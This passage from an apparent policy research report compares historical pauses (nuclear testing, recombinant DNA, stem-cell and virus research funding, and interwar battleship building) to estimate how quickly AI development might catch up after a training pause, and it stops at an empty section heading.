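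Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, thought atmospheric tests would help military development but that the country would be safe without them for the time being. If he was right, counting the tests the United States missed overstates what it lost. The moratorium would then have delayed important capabilities only slightly, whether or not the 1962 tests made up for the delay.

Many of the 1962 tests may have been brought forward from later years, as both sides had done in 1958, rather than making up for tests missed during the moratorium. Norris and Cochran attribute the large American total for 1962 to the expectation that a treaty would soon end tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The three powers signed that treaty in August 1963. Soviet testing also fits this explanation. It stopped altogether in 1963 and then ran at 9 to 18 tests a year until 1967, close to the 1957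 figure of 16.

The surge therefore probably erased most of the delay for weapons that were already designed and only needed testing, and less of it for weapons that depended on the results of earlier tests. No record cited here shows when a particular weapon would have entered service without the moratorium, so the share of the delay in weapon development that was erased is unknown.

### What carries over to AI

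A halt on training runs resembles the moratorium if it stops the last and most visible step while researchers keep working on everything that leads up to it. A laboratory could end such a pause with several finished plans for new models and the data and code to train them. Its first months would then be busier than normal, like the Soviet test series of autumn 1961. A laboratory that had reassigned its training staff and rented out its chips would restart more slowly, as the Americans did in the Pacific.

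The Soviet figure of 11 is nevertheless a poor guide to the resumption speed of AI, because it counts tests rather than gains in capability. Designers use nuclear tests to learn whether a weapon works, and some tests serve other purposes, such as measuring the effects of an explosion on military equipment. A training run, by contrast, produces the stronger system itself. The closest AI counterpart would be the number of training runs started after a pause, and many of those could fail or bring only small improvements.

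A surge in AI might also last longer. Each nuclear test destroys the device, so the Soviet Union used up its stock, and its rate fell from about 177 tests a year in late 1961 to 79 in 1962. Chips can be reused after a training run. A laboratory could exhaust its backlog of ideas and still have more computing power than before the pause, which is closer to the lasting increase in Gan's model.

The superpowers had reasons to hurry that a domestic AI pause might lack. A Soviet negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, maintained that his country had resumed testing because the United States was ahead, and Kennedy cited the Soviet tests when he announced American ones. Neither country could inspect the other, so each had reason to fear that waiting would leave it behind. A government that halted all its own AI laboratories together and could inspect them would remove part of that fear, but the companies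 would still compete for customers after the pause, and the halt would not cover laboratories abroad. The moratorium is a closer match for an AI pause between countries, although with AI they may have much less time to respond to a secret restart.

The moratorium is evidence about early pauses because people designed the weapons throughout. A bomb test gave the Soviet Union more data, but it did not add to the number of physicists who could design the next bomb. After a late pause, the first successful training run could also add to the workforce, by producing a model that helps design the next one.

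## The recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974 to 1976

The biologists who agreed in July 1974 to put off certain genetic experiments had been able to do them for little more than a year, whereas the United States had been testing nuclear weapons for thirteen years when it stopped in 1958. The biologists deferred only part of their work, for seven months, and then resumed under rules that stayed strict until the end of 1978. While the strict rules still applied, a team got bacteria to make human insulin for the first time, using a method that avoided those rules.

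### Which experiments stopped

Recombinant DNA work transfers genes from the cells of one species to those of another. Talbot describes the usual procedure in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. Researchers remove a plasmid, a small loop of DNA, from a bacterium and cut it open with an enzyme. They cut DNA from another organism, such as a frog or a person, in the same way and mix the two. Some of the loops take up a piece of the foreign DNA. The researchers put these loops back into bacteria, which copy the foreign piece every time they divide. Biologists call this cloning a gene. If the bacteria also make the protein the gene encodes, they can produce large amounts of a hormone such as insulin.

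The usual host, *Escherichia coli*, also lives in the human gut, so biologists feared that escaped bacteria could spread a harmful gene among people. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts how this fear led Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, to suspend a planned experiment in 1971, three years before the wider moratorium. The experiment would have put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*. His student Janet Mertz later found a much simpler way of joining DNA. By June 1972 she had made the virus-and-plasmid molecule, but she sterilised it instead of putting it into bacteria.

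Two other Californian scientists, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, used her method on plasmids that carried no viral genes, and by March 1973 they had bacteria copying the joined DNA. Later that year they and John Morrow, another of Berg's students, cloned a frog gene. The field lost little time, but Berg's group never regained its lead. The stopped-clock model predicts such a loss for a laboratory that pauses alone, although here rivals also adopted the group's method.

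The wider halt began with a letter of 26 July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, in which Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. The first was building plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The second was joining DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The signatories asked colleagues only to weigh carefully any plan to clone ordinary animal DNA. They also called for an international meeting and for guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research in the United States.

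Scientists kept to the request. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a US bioethics commission, Cook-Deegan says he knows of no breach during the voluntary phase.

### From a voluntary halt to graded rules

About 150 scientists from 15 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They recommended that most experiments go ahead, with safety measures matched to the estimated risk. An NIH committee adopted their draft recommendations as interim rules almost at once, and the NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976.

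The guidelines banned some experiments and assigned each of the rest a level of physical containment, from P1 to P4. P1 was an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory. At P4, researchers worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets and showered before leaving. The guidelines also required weakened bacteria for some work. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the middle grade of weakened strain had to be so fragile that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

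Some towns went further. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to P3 and P4 work at Harvard University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It appointed a review board that included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating oil business. None of the members knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended letting the research proceed with a few extra precautions, and the council agreed in February 1977. Gil (1978) reported in *A Scientific Race* that Harvard's special containment laboratory did not begin work until Halloween 1978. That was about twenty months after the council's decision, but the federal guidelines would have required such a laboratory even without Cambridge's intervention.

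Experts at a workshop in June 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not make it dangerous. NIH lowered most containment levels in December 1978 and exempted some experiments. It then revised the guidelines about every three months, mostly to loosen them further.

| Period | Rules in force | Months | Dated results |
|---|---|---|---|
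| July 1974 to February 1975 | Voluntary deferral of two types of experiment | 7 | Stanford's patent application for the basic technique |
| February 1975 to June 1976 | Interim NIH rules | 16 | Founding of Genentech, a company set up to use the technique |
| June 1976 to December 1978 | Full NIH guidelines | 30 | Clone of the rat insulin gene; somatostatin and human insulin from bacteria |
| After December 1978 | Guidelines with repeated relaxations | – | Approval of human insulin from bacteria as a medicine, in 1982 |

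Genentech announced in December 1977 that bacteria had made somatostatin, a human hormone. Bacteria made human insulin in August 1978, according to Invention & Technology's *The New Insulin*. Both results came before the first major relaxation of the rules, so they cannot be part of a surge caused by it.

### How the rules steered the insulin race

Three American teams were trying to get bacteria to make insulin. Howard Goodman's group at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Walter Gilbert's at Harvard wanted to clone the natural gene. The guidelines allowed them to do this with human DNA only in a P4 laboratory, because natural DNA might carry unknown and harmful fragments.

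In the DNA Learning Center interview *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, Gilbert recalls flying to England with students and "a laboratory in a kit". His group spent a month at Porton Down, the British germ warfare establishment, trying and failing to make human insulin in bacteria.

Boyer, who had co-founded Genentech in April 1976, did not want to work in a P4 laboratory. In February 1977 he arranged for two chemists at the City of Hope hospital, Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, to build an insulin gene from chemicals. A synthetic gene contained no unknown fragments, so the restrictions on natural human DNA did not apply to it. Riggs later said that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan". Yi argues that without Asilomar a different team might have won.

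The rules help explain why Boyer changed his method, but Genentech might have beaten the universities without them. A study in the National Academies' *Sources of Medical Technology* (1995) attributes Genentech's success to its having different goals from university departments. Genentech wanted a product, so it had reason to prefer a gene designed to produce insulin, whereas academic biologists also wanted to learn how the natural gene was built.

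At UCSF, the rules delayed the cloning of the rat insulin gene by weeks. Axel Ullrich, a researcher there, first cloned it between mid-January and early March 1977. He used a plasmid that NIH's committee had approved but its director had not yet certified, apparently because he did not know the difference between approval and certification. He destroyed the clones on 19 March and repeated the work with another plasmid after NIH certified it on 18 April. The repeat took about three weeks, compared with nearly seven for the original experiment, and ended roughly ten weeks after the first success.

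Going by these dates, Ullrich worked about twice as fast the second time, presumably because he could still use what he had learned from making the destroyed clones. But this speed later made some people suspect that the team had not done the published experiment as described, and a federal judge questioned the official findings on the affair. Cook-Deegan notes that the replacement plasmid was technically inferior to the one Ullrich had to give up, and less safe.

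### What went on growing

Biologists could continue every experiment outside the two deferred types. They could clone bacterial genes that raised no new risk, and animal genes if they judged the risk acceptable. This work gave them practice with the enzymes and plasmids they would need for the deferred experiments.

Researchers' methods improved too. By January 1977, Boyer's laboratory at UCSF had developed the plasmid that Ullrich first used. Chemists learned to make longer stretches of DNA more quickly, which made a synthetic insulin gene practical. The restrictions led to some of the new methods. Biologists had to breed weakened bacteria to meet the containment rules, and these strains let them do experiments that would otherwise have needed a more secure laboratory.

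Commercial interest grew fastest. Two months before Berg's letter, a newspaper article about the frog gene had suggested that bacteria could grow insulin for diabetics. Stanford's licensing manager saw it and persuaded Cohen to seek a patent. Stanford applied in November 1974, during the voluntary halt, because its legal deadline was about to pass. The patent office provisionally accepted most of the claims about methods in March 1975, a month after Asilomar. This encouraged Boyer to found Genentech, which soon received $100,000 from a venture capital firm. NSF, the US government's science funding agency, reports that a producer of animal insulin had signed contracts with two research teams before Genentech began competing with them.

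The guidelines also bound only institutions that took federal funds, as did later government funding halts in biology, so companies using only private money were exempt. Sixteen bills on recombinant DNA failed in Congress, including several meant to extend the guidelines to companies, and NIH did not give companies a formal way to comply voluntarily until 1980. Genentech still had reason to choose an approach that the guidelines allowed, because it was paying for work in university laboratories that had to follow them and it hoped to sell a medicine to a nervous public.

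### How much time the field lost

The voluntary halt could have directly delayed the deferred experiments by about seven months. It probably delayed human insulin much less, because the team that made it first needed neither tumour viruses nor new kinds of antibiotic resistance. That team's method depended on DNA synthesis and money, which both kept growing. The halt could still have slowed insulin indirectly if caution about animal DNA discouraged researchers whose work the halt did not strictly cover.

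The restrictive rules lasted more than six times as long as the voluntary halt and probably caused more delay. They kept Gilbert from working on the human gene at Harvard and limited him to a month in a borrowed laboratory. At UCSF, Ullrich had the rat gene about seventeen months before bacteria made human insulin, and with fewer restrictions his colleagues might have used that time to clone the human gene and get bacteria to make insulin from it. But the synthetic route may have been quicker, and by steering Boyer towards it, the rules could even have led to human insulin sooner.

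Nobody can calculate the share erased or the resumption speed for the field as a whole, because Cohen and Boyer first copied joined DNA in bacteria only sixteen months before Berg's letter, too short a time to establish a trend. The field's later growth is not evidence of catch-up, since a useful new method would probably have spread quickly with or without a moratorium. Several groups were planning such experiments in 1974, and in 1983 Talbot counted thousands of laboratories using the technique.

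Later judgements of the delay are mostly mild. The National Library of Medicine concludes that the voluntary moratorium "slowed progress briefly" and that common rules then helped research move forward safely. Berg thought the technology's eventual success might owe much to the early caution. If they are right, the halt earned public trust that saved time later, a benefit that the models of accumulated inputs leave out. Cook-Deegan is more critical and thinks the rules distorted scientific competition in surprising ways. Francis Black of Yale had predicted more serious harm at a 1973 meeting on laboratory hazards, where he warned that safety precautions would reduce the number of grants and lengthen the search for a way to control cancer. Insulin's quick arrival does not refute him, because he had in mind research using tumour viruses, which the moratorium and the guidelines restricted far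 more heavily than work on insulin.

Laboratory rules were also only one source of delay for a finished medicine. *Human insulin from recombinant DNA technology* (1983) reports that the company developing insulin for sale began before any federal guidelines covered large-scale production, and that it had to win acceptance for production on that scale as well as prove the product safe. Regulators approved the insulin four years after bacteria first produced it, a period more than six times as long as the voluntary halt.

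In the insulin race, Genentech reached the goal by a different method while the restrictions continued, not by working through a backlog of postponed experiments. AI developers might similarly use post-training to reach a milestone if a pause banned only large pre-training runs. This is a reason to check how developers reached a milestone before attributing a short delay to catch-up.

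## Funding halts for stem cells and for risky virus research

The formula for accumulated research assumes that a field restarts at full capacity on the day a halt ends. Two American halts on federal funding did not fit that assumption. Research on human embryonic stem cells began to recover about five years before the government lifted its limit, while some research that could make viruses more dangerous was still without funding more than a year after its pause ended. Both halts applied only to people who took federal funds, as did the rules that followed the 1974 moratorium.

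### The stem-cell limit of 2001

An embryonic stem cell can renew itself and develop into any of the body's more than 200 cell types. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin first isolated human ones in 1998. He used money from a company, Geron, at a time when Congress barred federal funding for research that created or destroyed embryos. In August 2000 the NIH announced that it would fund work on existing cell lines (stocks of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory) and invited proposals. President George W. Bush's new administration put those proposals on hold.

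In August 2001 Bush announced a compromise. Federal money could pay for research on existing stem cell lines, but not for making or studying new ones, while companies, donors and states could fund whatever they liked. The policy allowed the first federal grants in the field, so it was a halt only compared with what scientists had expected. The existing lines were a poor substitute for new ones because mouse cells had contaminated most of them.

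Scientists who worked on new stem cell lines while holding federal grants for old ones had to keep two separate laboratories. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute said in The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* that he was "limiting my effort in this field" because the work had become time-consuming and took resources from other things.

### How far American research fell behind

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated the effect by counting how many papers each year cited 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells from before the policy. They treated each citation as a sign that somebody was building on the discovery, and compared American papers with foreign ones.

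American science was losing ground to other countries in many fields, so a fall in the American share of stem-cell research would not by itself show that the policy was responsible. The researchers therefore made the same comparison for RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. That field also had a breakthrough by American scientists in 1998, but it faced no funding limit, and laboratories could not easily switch between the two fields. The estimated effect of the policy is how much further American stem-cell research fell behind foreign work than the trend in RNA interference would predict.

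On this measure, American research was 51 percent below its expected level in 2001, 59 percent below in 2002 and 2003, and 29 percent below from 2004 to 2007. The lowest yearly estimate was for 2003, at 60 percent below the expected level. By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically significant, although the limit stayed in force until March 2009.

Scientists at the 25 leading American research universities produced much of the recovery. Their output fell in 2002 and 2003 and then returned almost to its expected level, while other American institutions had only partly recovered by 2007. Interviewees told Furman and colleagues that the limit mattered less where private money was easy to find. Harvard, for example, set up a stem-cell institute in 2004 that had attracted about $50 million from donors by 2006. Nationally, private funding seems to have roughly matched public funding.

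Foreign partners also helped. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell behind only in 2001, whereas papers by Americans alone were affected more. State governments also promised money, but it came too late to start the recovery. New Jersey was the first state to pay out research grants, in December 2005, and by 2007 researchers had received only a small part of the money the states had approved.

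If each year's expected output counts equally, the estimated shortfalls from 2001 to 2007 add up to about 2.9 years of lost American research. Returning to the normal pace doesn't recover that work. American scientists would have had to work well above that pace for years, and the study reports no such surge. Research abroad kept growing until 2004, however, so the field as a whole lost less than American laboratories did.

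The size of the shortfall is open to dispute. When Furman and colleagues used research on adult and animal stem cells as the comparison, American work fell short only in 2002 and 2003. They distrust that comparison because scientists kept out of one field could move into the other, which would make both look alike. They also acknowledge that uncertainty about the policy may have discouraged research more than the policy itself did. Britain, Israel and several Asian countries were increasing their support at the time, which would have widened the gap even if American research had not slowed. In *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells*, Löser, Kobold and colleagues (2012) saw no decline and describe the American contribution as high throughout the decade. The early dip is the safest finding because it appears in every comparison Furman and colleagues made.

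The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* argues that the limit increased total funding by prompting states, industry and philanthropists to contribute. Funding could still have fallen short at first, because new donors and state agencies needed several years to start paying out.

### After the limit ended

President Obama's order of March 2009 opened federal funding to research on newer stem cell lines. The NIH did not approve the first of them until December, and political and legal disputes then made future funding uncertain again. Federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research had already grown under the earlier limit, from about $24 million in 2005 to $88 million in 2008. Three years after the order, Owen-Smith, Scott and McCormick (2012) were still calling for larger and steadier support in *Expand and Regularize Federal Funding for Human Pluripotent Stem Cell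 Research*.

*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* extended the comparison to 2010, using almost 80,000 articles on stem cells and about 14,000 on RNA interference. It suggests that the limit had consequences in the United States and abroad. But its data end only a year after the NIH approved the first new lines, which is too soon to show whether lifting the limit caused a surge.

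### The virus-research pause of 2014

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Most of the controversy concerns experiments that could make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. In 2012 two groups reported making a bird flu virus that could pass between ferrets through the air. Their work prompted a year-long moratorium on research with that virus, according to Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*.

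A wider halt followed in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at government laboratories. The US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It also stopped work under existing contracts and asked scientists with existing grants to pause voluntarily. Computer modelling and most monitoring of natural influenza viruses could continue. HHS's *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014), a set of answers from the US health department, gave 12 months as the intended length of the policy review that would end the pause, but the pause lasted 38 months.

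The halt was incomplete because officials could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. According to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*, the government paused 21 projects and eventually funded 10 of them through exemptions.

When the pause ended in December 2017, a new review framework replaced it. A panel from across the health department had to examine the riskiest proposals before the NIH could fund them, in addition to the usual scientific review. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reports that the framework had eight criteria. Scientists had to show, for instance, that no safer method would answer the question equally well, and that they could respond quickly to an accident.

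ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, the health department's official tally, lists only four projects that the panel has reviewed since 2017. Two of them had passed scientific review in 2013 but lost permission for their risky experiments in the 2014 pause. The researchers moved the money to other work within the same grants. The NIH sent both projects to the panel in 2018 and released the money in 2019, more than four years after the pause began and more than a year after it ended. Funding for both has since ended. The panel rejected the risky parts of the other two proposals, which it received in 2019 and 2024.

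The small number of reviews doesn't necessarily mean that little research took place. Some of the paused projects may have changed their aims or fallen outside the new definition. Agencies had to refer only research that they "reasonably anticipated" would involve an enhanced pathogen. Congress's audit office, the GAO, found in 2023 that this test could be interpreted subjectively and inconsistently, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds*. The health department therefore could not be sure that it was seeing every proposal it should. The four reviews show how slow the official route was, but they can't be used to estimate how quickly the whole field resumed research.

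### From suspension to a ban

The government announced another policy in May 2024 and gave agencies a year to put it into effect. In May 2025, as that period ended, President Donald Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy and to suspend funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in the meantime. The NIH suspended such projects in June. According to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), the health department said all of this research was still suspended.

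The replacement, dated 20 July 2026, prohibits federal funding for research that it classes as dangerous. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) explains that the rules can apply to any biological agent, rather than mainly to those on a fixed list. Institutions that take federal money must check all their life-science research against the new criteria. Borderline projects need approval from an independent body, and institutions or researchers that break the rules can lose eligibility for funding for up to five years. Agencies have until mid-November to explain how they will apply the policy.

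Forty projects suspended in 2025 remain suspended, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The article quotes Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, who thinks the policy is meant to discourage all infectious-disease research. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter controls, fears it could prove too loose or too strict in practice. It is too early to measure the effect, but scientists who cannot tell whether an experiment is allowed have reason to choose another subject.

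### Why recovery took different paths

Stem-cell scientists lost one source of money but could turn to others. The accounts of the virus pause describe no similar rush of donors, and the pause also affected some foreign laboratories. Ron Fouchier, a virologist in the Netherlands, had bird flu proposals that were approved but on hold, and he hoped to resubmit them when the pause ended.

Demand for the results probably explains much of the difference. Opponents of stem-cell research objected to the destruction of embryos, but donors who did not share that objection could hope for treatments for diseases such as diabetes. Scientists disagree about whether the results of risky virus research are useful enough to justify the danger. Of eight experts interviewed by the GAO, four thought such work had helped produce vaccines and treatments, four disagreed, and seven agreed that it carried safety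 or security risks. A donor who funded it during the halt would have been paying for work that many experts wanted to stop.

The two groups also faced different approval rules. A stem-cell scientist with private money and a separate laboratory could study new lines without asking the NIH. A virologist whose proposal went to the panel had to submit a risk-benefit analysis and a safety plan, and might still be refused. Paul Duprex, a microbiologist at Boston University, told CIDRAP that the pause had left colleagues' work in limbo and that scientists had spent much time justifying that work.

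Neither set of sources reports how many researchers left permanently. Some stem-cell scientists seem to have moved to adult or animal cells, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin studied bird flu without live virus during the pause. Kawaoka planned new live-virus proposals as soon as the pause ended, so established scientists did not necessarily lose interest. A halt of more than three years is harder on junior researchers, who may finish their training in another subject and have no reason to return.

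### Restarts that come early, late or only in part

The accumulated-research formula can include these cases with two changes. Let r be the date when research really restarts, which may differ from the date when the ban ends, and let k be the share of normal capacity that returns. As before, g is the growth rate of capacity, m is the time to the milestone without a pause, and T is the date when researchers reach it. Then

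exp(gT) = exp(gr) + [exp(gm) − 1]/k

The table applies this to a twelve-month ban and a milestone 24 months away, with capacity normally doubling every year. The scenarios are illustrations, not estimates for either field.

| Scenario | Delay, in months | Share erased | Resumption speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other funders restore full capacity after 6 months | 1.7 | 86% | 1.4 |
| Full capacity returns when the ban ends | 3.9 | 68% | 2 |
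| Approval takes 6 months after the ban ends | 6.5 | 46% | 2.8 |
| Half of capacity never returns | 12.0 | 0% | 1 |
| Three quarters of capacity never returns | 21.7 | −81% | 0.5 |

Stem-cell research resembles the first scenario, except that its substitute funding built up over years. The two virus projects that had to wait until 2019 resemble the third. In the last scenario, lasting deterrence, researchers fall further behind after the ban ends, so the delay grows longer than the ban and the share erased becomes negative.

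Slow approval and lost capacity both lengthen the delay, but waiting for approval acts like a longer pause and makes progress faster once work resumes, whereas losing people and money makes it slower. A government that ended an AI pause by requiring a licence for each large training run would therefore lengthen the delay, but it could also make the eventual jump larger if laboratories kept buying chips while they waited.

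A ban on public money would do little to AI companies that rely on investors and customers. They might still recover unevenly from a halt, as the American universities did, because the richest laboratories would be best able to keep their staff and chips. Lasting deterrence is more plausible after an early pause than a late one. In both of these fields people did the research, so capacity fell when they turned to other work. Once AI systems can do most AI research, a laboratory could lose many of its scientists and still restart with most of its research capacity.

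## The battleship building halt and the search for other examples

The halts in nuclear testing and biology are well known because they were controversial, so they are weak evidence of how often a paused technology catches up. Jeffrey Heninger looked for cases more systematically in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, a December 2023 study for AI Impacts. His short answer was "No", with land speed records as a partial exception. A commenter proposed a case he had not considered, the limits on battleship building between the two world wars.

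### What would count as an example

Heninger looked for technologies that stopped progressing for an outside reason, such as a law or a war, while their most important input kept improving. For AI that input is chips, and for vehicles it is engines. He also required that progress after the restart be unusually fast because of the better input. He excluded technologies that stalled because the engineering became harder, since they provide little evidence about the effects of a policy.

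He looked through several hundred graphs in two collections for a steady trend, followed by a flat stretch and then a steep climb back to the trend. The Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which track a product's cost and output over time. AI Impacts' own investigation of sudden technological progress has 21 case studies, most of which chart successive records. He also tried to think of technologies that governments had banned and later fully legalised.

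The graph that fitted best showed the capacity of optical cables, but its flat stretch came from the technology itself. Most new generations of cable required one major change. The fourth required three at once, so the improvement came later and was larger. Particle accelerators also alternated between slow and fast progress, as physicists exhausted one design and invented another.

Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, did have an outside cause. Manufacturing improved during the ban and other countries kept producing alcohol, so American producers could have restarted with much lower costs. Heninger found no data that covered costs both before and after the ban. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before, which he takes as a sign that alcohol did not suddenly become much cheaper. This is weak evidence, because the ban ended during the Great Depression, when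 people had less to spend.

### Land speed records

Heninger's closest example is the land speed record. He fitted a trend to the records from 1920 to 1940 and extended it to 2000. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War moved industry to other work. The next record came in 1947, but significant progress did not resume until 1963. The record then rose extremely fast for two years, almost reached the old trend, and stalled again.

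Engines kept improving in the meantime. Engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft during the war, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 airliner entered service. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963. The war therefore accounts for only the first part of the 24-year gap. For most of the rest, jet engines existed but builders of record cars could not easily get them.

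The fast progress probably ended because it came from a single change, the switch to jet engines. After that, builders needed still better engines or better cars, and they had little money for either. Heninger notes that the record has no strategic or economic importance and that even the most expensive cars cost only millions or tens of millions of dollars. He thinks that if the record had mattered more, somebody might have built a jet car earlier and progress would have been smoother. AI companies have far more money, so their catch-up could last longer.

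### The battleship holiday

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the five main naval powers agreed to stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for ten years and to scrap many that they already had. Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), an article by a naval history blogger who writes as Bean, describes these terms and a few exceptions. The United States could finish two ships that were more than 90 percent complete, and Britain could build two new ones. Japan kept the *Mutsu*, which schoolchildren's donations had largely paid for.

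After the ten years, a navy could replace a battleship that was at least 20 years old with a ship of no more than 35,000 tons. A treaty signed in London in 1930 extended the halt by five years. Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave the treaty system, and the main limits expired at the end of 1936.

The 1922 treaty included a timetable for the replacements, so we can compare what the navies were due to build with what they built. The table gives the timetable as signed and the same timetable delayed by five years, as the stopped-clock model predicts for the 1930 extension. The delayed figures are new calculations.

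| | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on capital ships, tons | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 |
| Existing or planned capital ships to scrap | 26 | 24 | 16 |
| Battleships completed, 1924 to 1936 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Replacements due by end of 1942, original timetable | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| Replacements due by end of 1942, five years late | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Battleships completed, 1937 to 1942 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
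| Replacements due by end of 1945, five years late | 11 | 11 | 7 |
| Battleships completed, 1937 to 1945 | 10 | 5 | 2 |

France and Italy, with limits of 175,000 tons each, both completed three battleships between 1937 and 1942.

None of the three largest navies caught up. The United States ended the war one ship short of the delayed timetable, close to the stopped-clock result of 0 percent erased. Britain and Japan fell further behind. Counting ships slightly understates later building, because Britain and the United States raised the size limit to 45,000 tons in 1938. The timetable was also a ceiling, so the navies might have built fewer ships than it allowed even without the extension. The war changed priorities too, and Britain completed none of the six *Lion*-class battleships it had planned.

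Britain had also lost some of its ability to build battleships. Naval Gazing reports that the long halt severely damaged the private companies that built them, and the Armstrong and Beardmore shipyards closed. Admiral David Beatty, one of the British delegates, had argued for slower building instead of a complete stop. American yards had little recent practice with battleships either. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Building Major Combatant Ships World War II*, only two yards completed a battleship in the 18 years to 1941, and each completed one. But the treaty set no limit on the number of cruisers, and American yards developed heavy cruisers continuously from 1926, which kept some shipbuilding skills in use.

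### Catch-up or rearmament

The commenter used aircraft carriers as the main evidence for overhang. During the halt, engineers built faster aircraft with stronger engines, and navies learned to launch and land them at sea and to attack ships with bombs and torpedoes. The United States entered the war with seven fleet carriers and one smaller escort carrier. Counting an escort carrier as 30 percent of a fleet carrier, the commenter calculated that American carrier strength rose about eightfold by 1945, from the equivalent of 7.3 fleet carriers to 61.2.

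But the treaty had capped carriers rather than halting them. It allowed the United States and Britain 135,000 tons each and let navies convert unfinished capital ships, as the Americans did with the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. Another commenter replied that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war, and that without the treaties or the war it would not have had more than 30 fleet carriers in 1945.

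The timing supports this reply, since the limits expired at the end of 1936 but the largest increase came after 1940. Comparing battleships with carriers also roughly separates the two causes. In a comment at Naval Gazing, Bean says that no true battleship laid down after its country entered a war was ready in time to fight in it. The ten new American battleships were therefore ordered in peacetime, after the limits had lapsed, and they show no catch-up. Most of the new carriers were ordered during the war. The United States could build them quickly because its industry was much larger than its treaty fleet required. Japan's economy was 18 percent the size of America's, but the treaty allowed Japan 60 percent as much tonnage.

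Heninger looked into the naval case after the commenter raised it. He found figures for the total tonnage of many navies from 1865 to 2011. These seemed to show overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but for no other great power. The commenter quoted figures in which American tonnage rose from about 2.0 million in 1940 to 11.3 million in 1945.

Bean then persuaded Heninger not to trust the data, which mixed warships with support ships and active ships with reserves. Some values also seemed wrong by a factor of ten. Heninger concluded that no dataset for the period was accurate even to within a factor of two. He also doubted that better data would help much, because a navy's tonnage mostly reflects how much its government chooses to spend in response to the international situation. He did not change his general conclusion.

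Heninger does not name the dataset, but its years match those of Crisher and Souva's *Power at Sea*. Under its stated rules, *Power at Sea* counts only active, armed warships. If Heninger used it, either Crisher and Souva applied their rules unevenly or some of Bean's criticisms are mistaken. *Power at sea 2.0* (2026) adds 20 variables, so somebody could now repeat the comparison with more detailed measures of each fleet, but they would still have to separate a treaty's effects from those of a war.

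### Why Heninger expects little catch-up

Heninger offers three explanations, which he calls speculative, for the lack of examples. One is that governments rarely lift a ban completely, because the coalition that won a temporary ban still exists when the ban is due to end, and the industry that opposed it has less money and influence. He cites a preprint that found that about 40 percent of policies narrowly passed in state referendums were still in force a century later. His example of a ban that left stricter rules behind is the recombinant DNA moratorium, which was narrower than he describes.

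This explanation concerns whether a pause ends, so it matters little for a twelve-month halt with a firm expiry date. The other two explanations (the loss of investors and staff, and weaker demand for the input) resemble the case in *Against "argument from overhang risk"*. Heninger adds that investors may return quickly, but people who have changed careers take longer to win back.

A pause reduces demand for an input more when the paused technology makes up a larger share of that input's market. AI is one of the main markets for graphics chips and the only market for Google's specialised AI chips, so Heninger expects a pause to slow progress in both. But record cars accounted for almost none of the demand for jet engines, which kept improving whether or not anyone was racing. The one case in his study with clear catch-up is therefore one where the halt could not affect the input, as the accumulated-research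 model would predict.

Nuclear power is his example of a field where people do not expect overhang. Reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. Supporters of nuclear power hope that looser rules would cut costs by a factor of ten, back to the level of the 1960s. Nobody expects the millionfold fall that would return costs to the old trend. A commenter answered that the cost of materials rules out such a fall with or without overhang. The commenter thought that better reactor designs had accumulated unused without the workers and factories needed to build them, so growth after deregulation would be slow while the industry rebuilt itself, then faster.

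### How much the missing examples show

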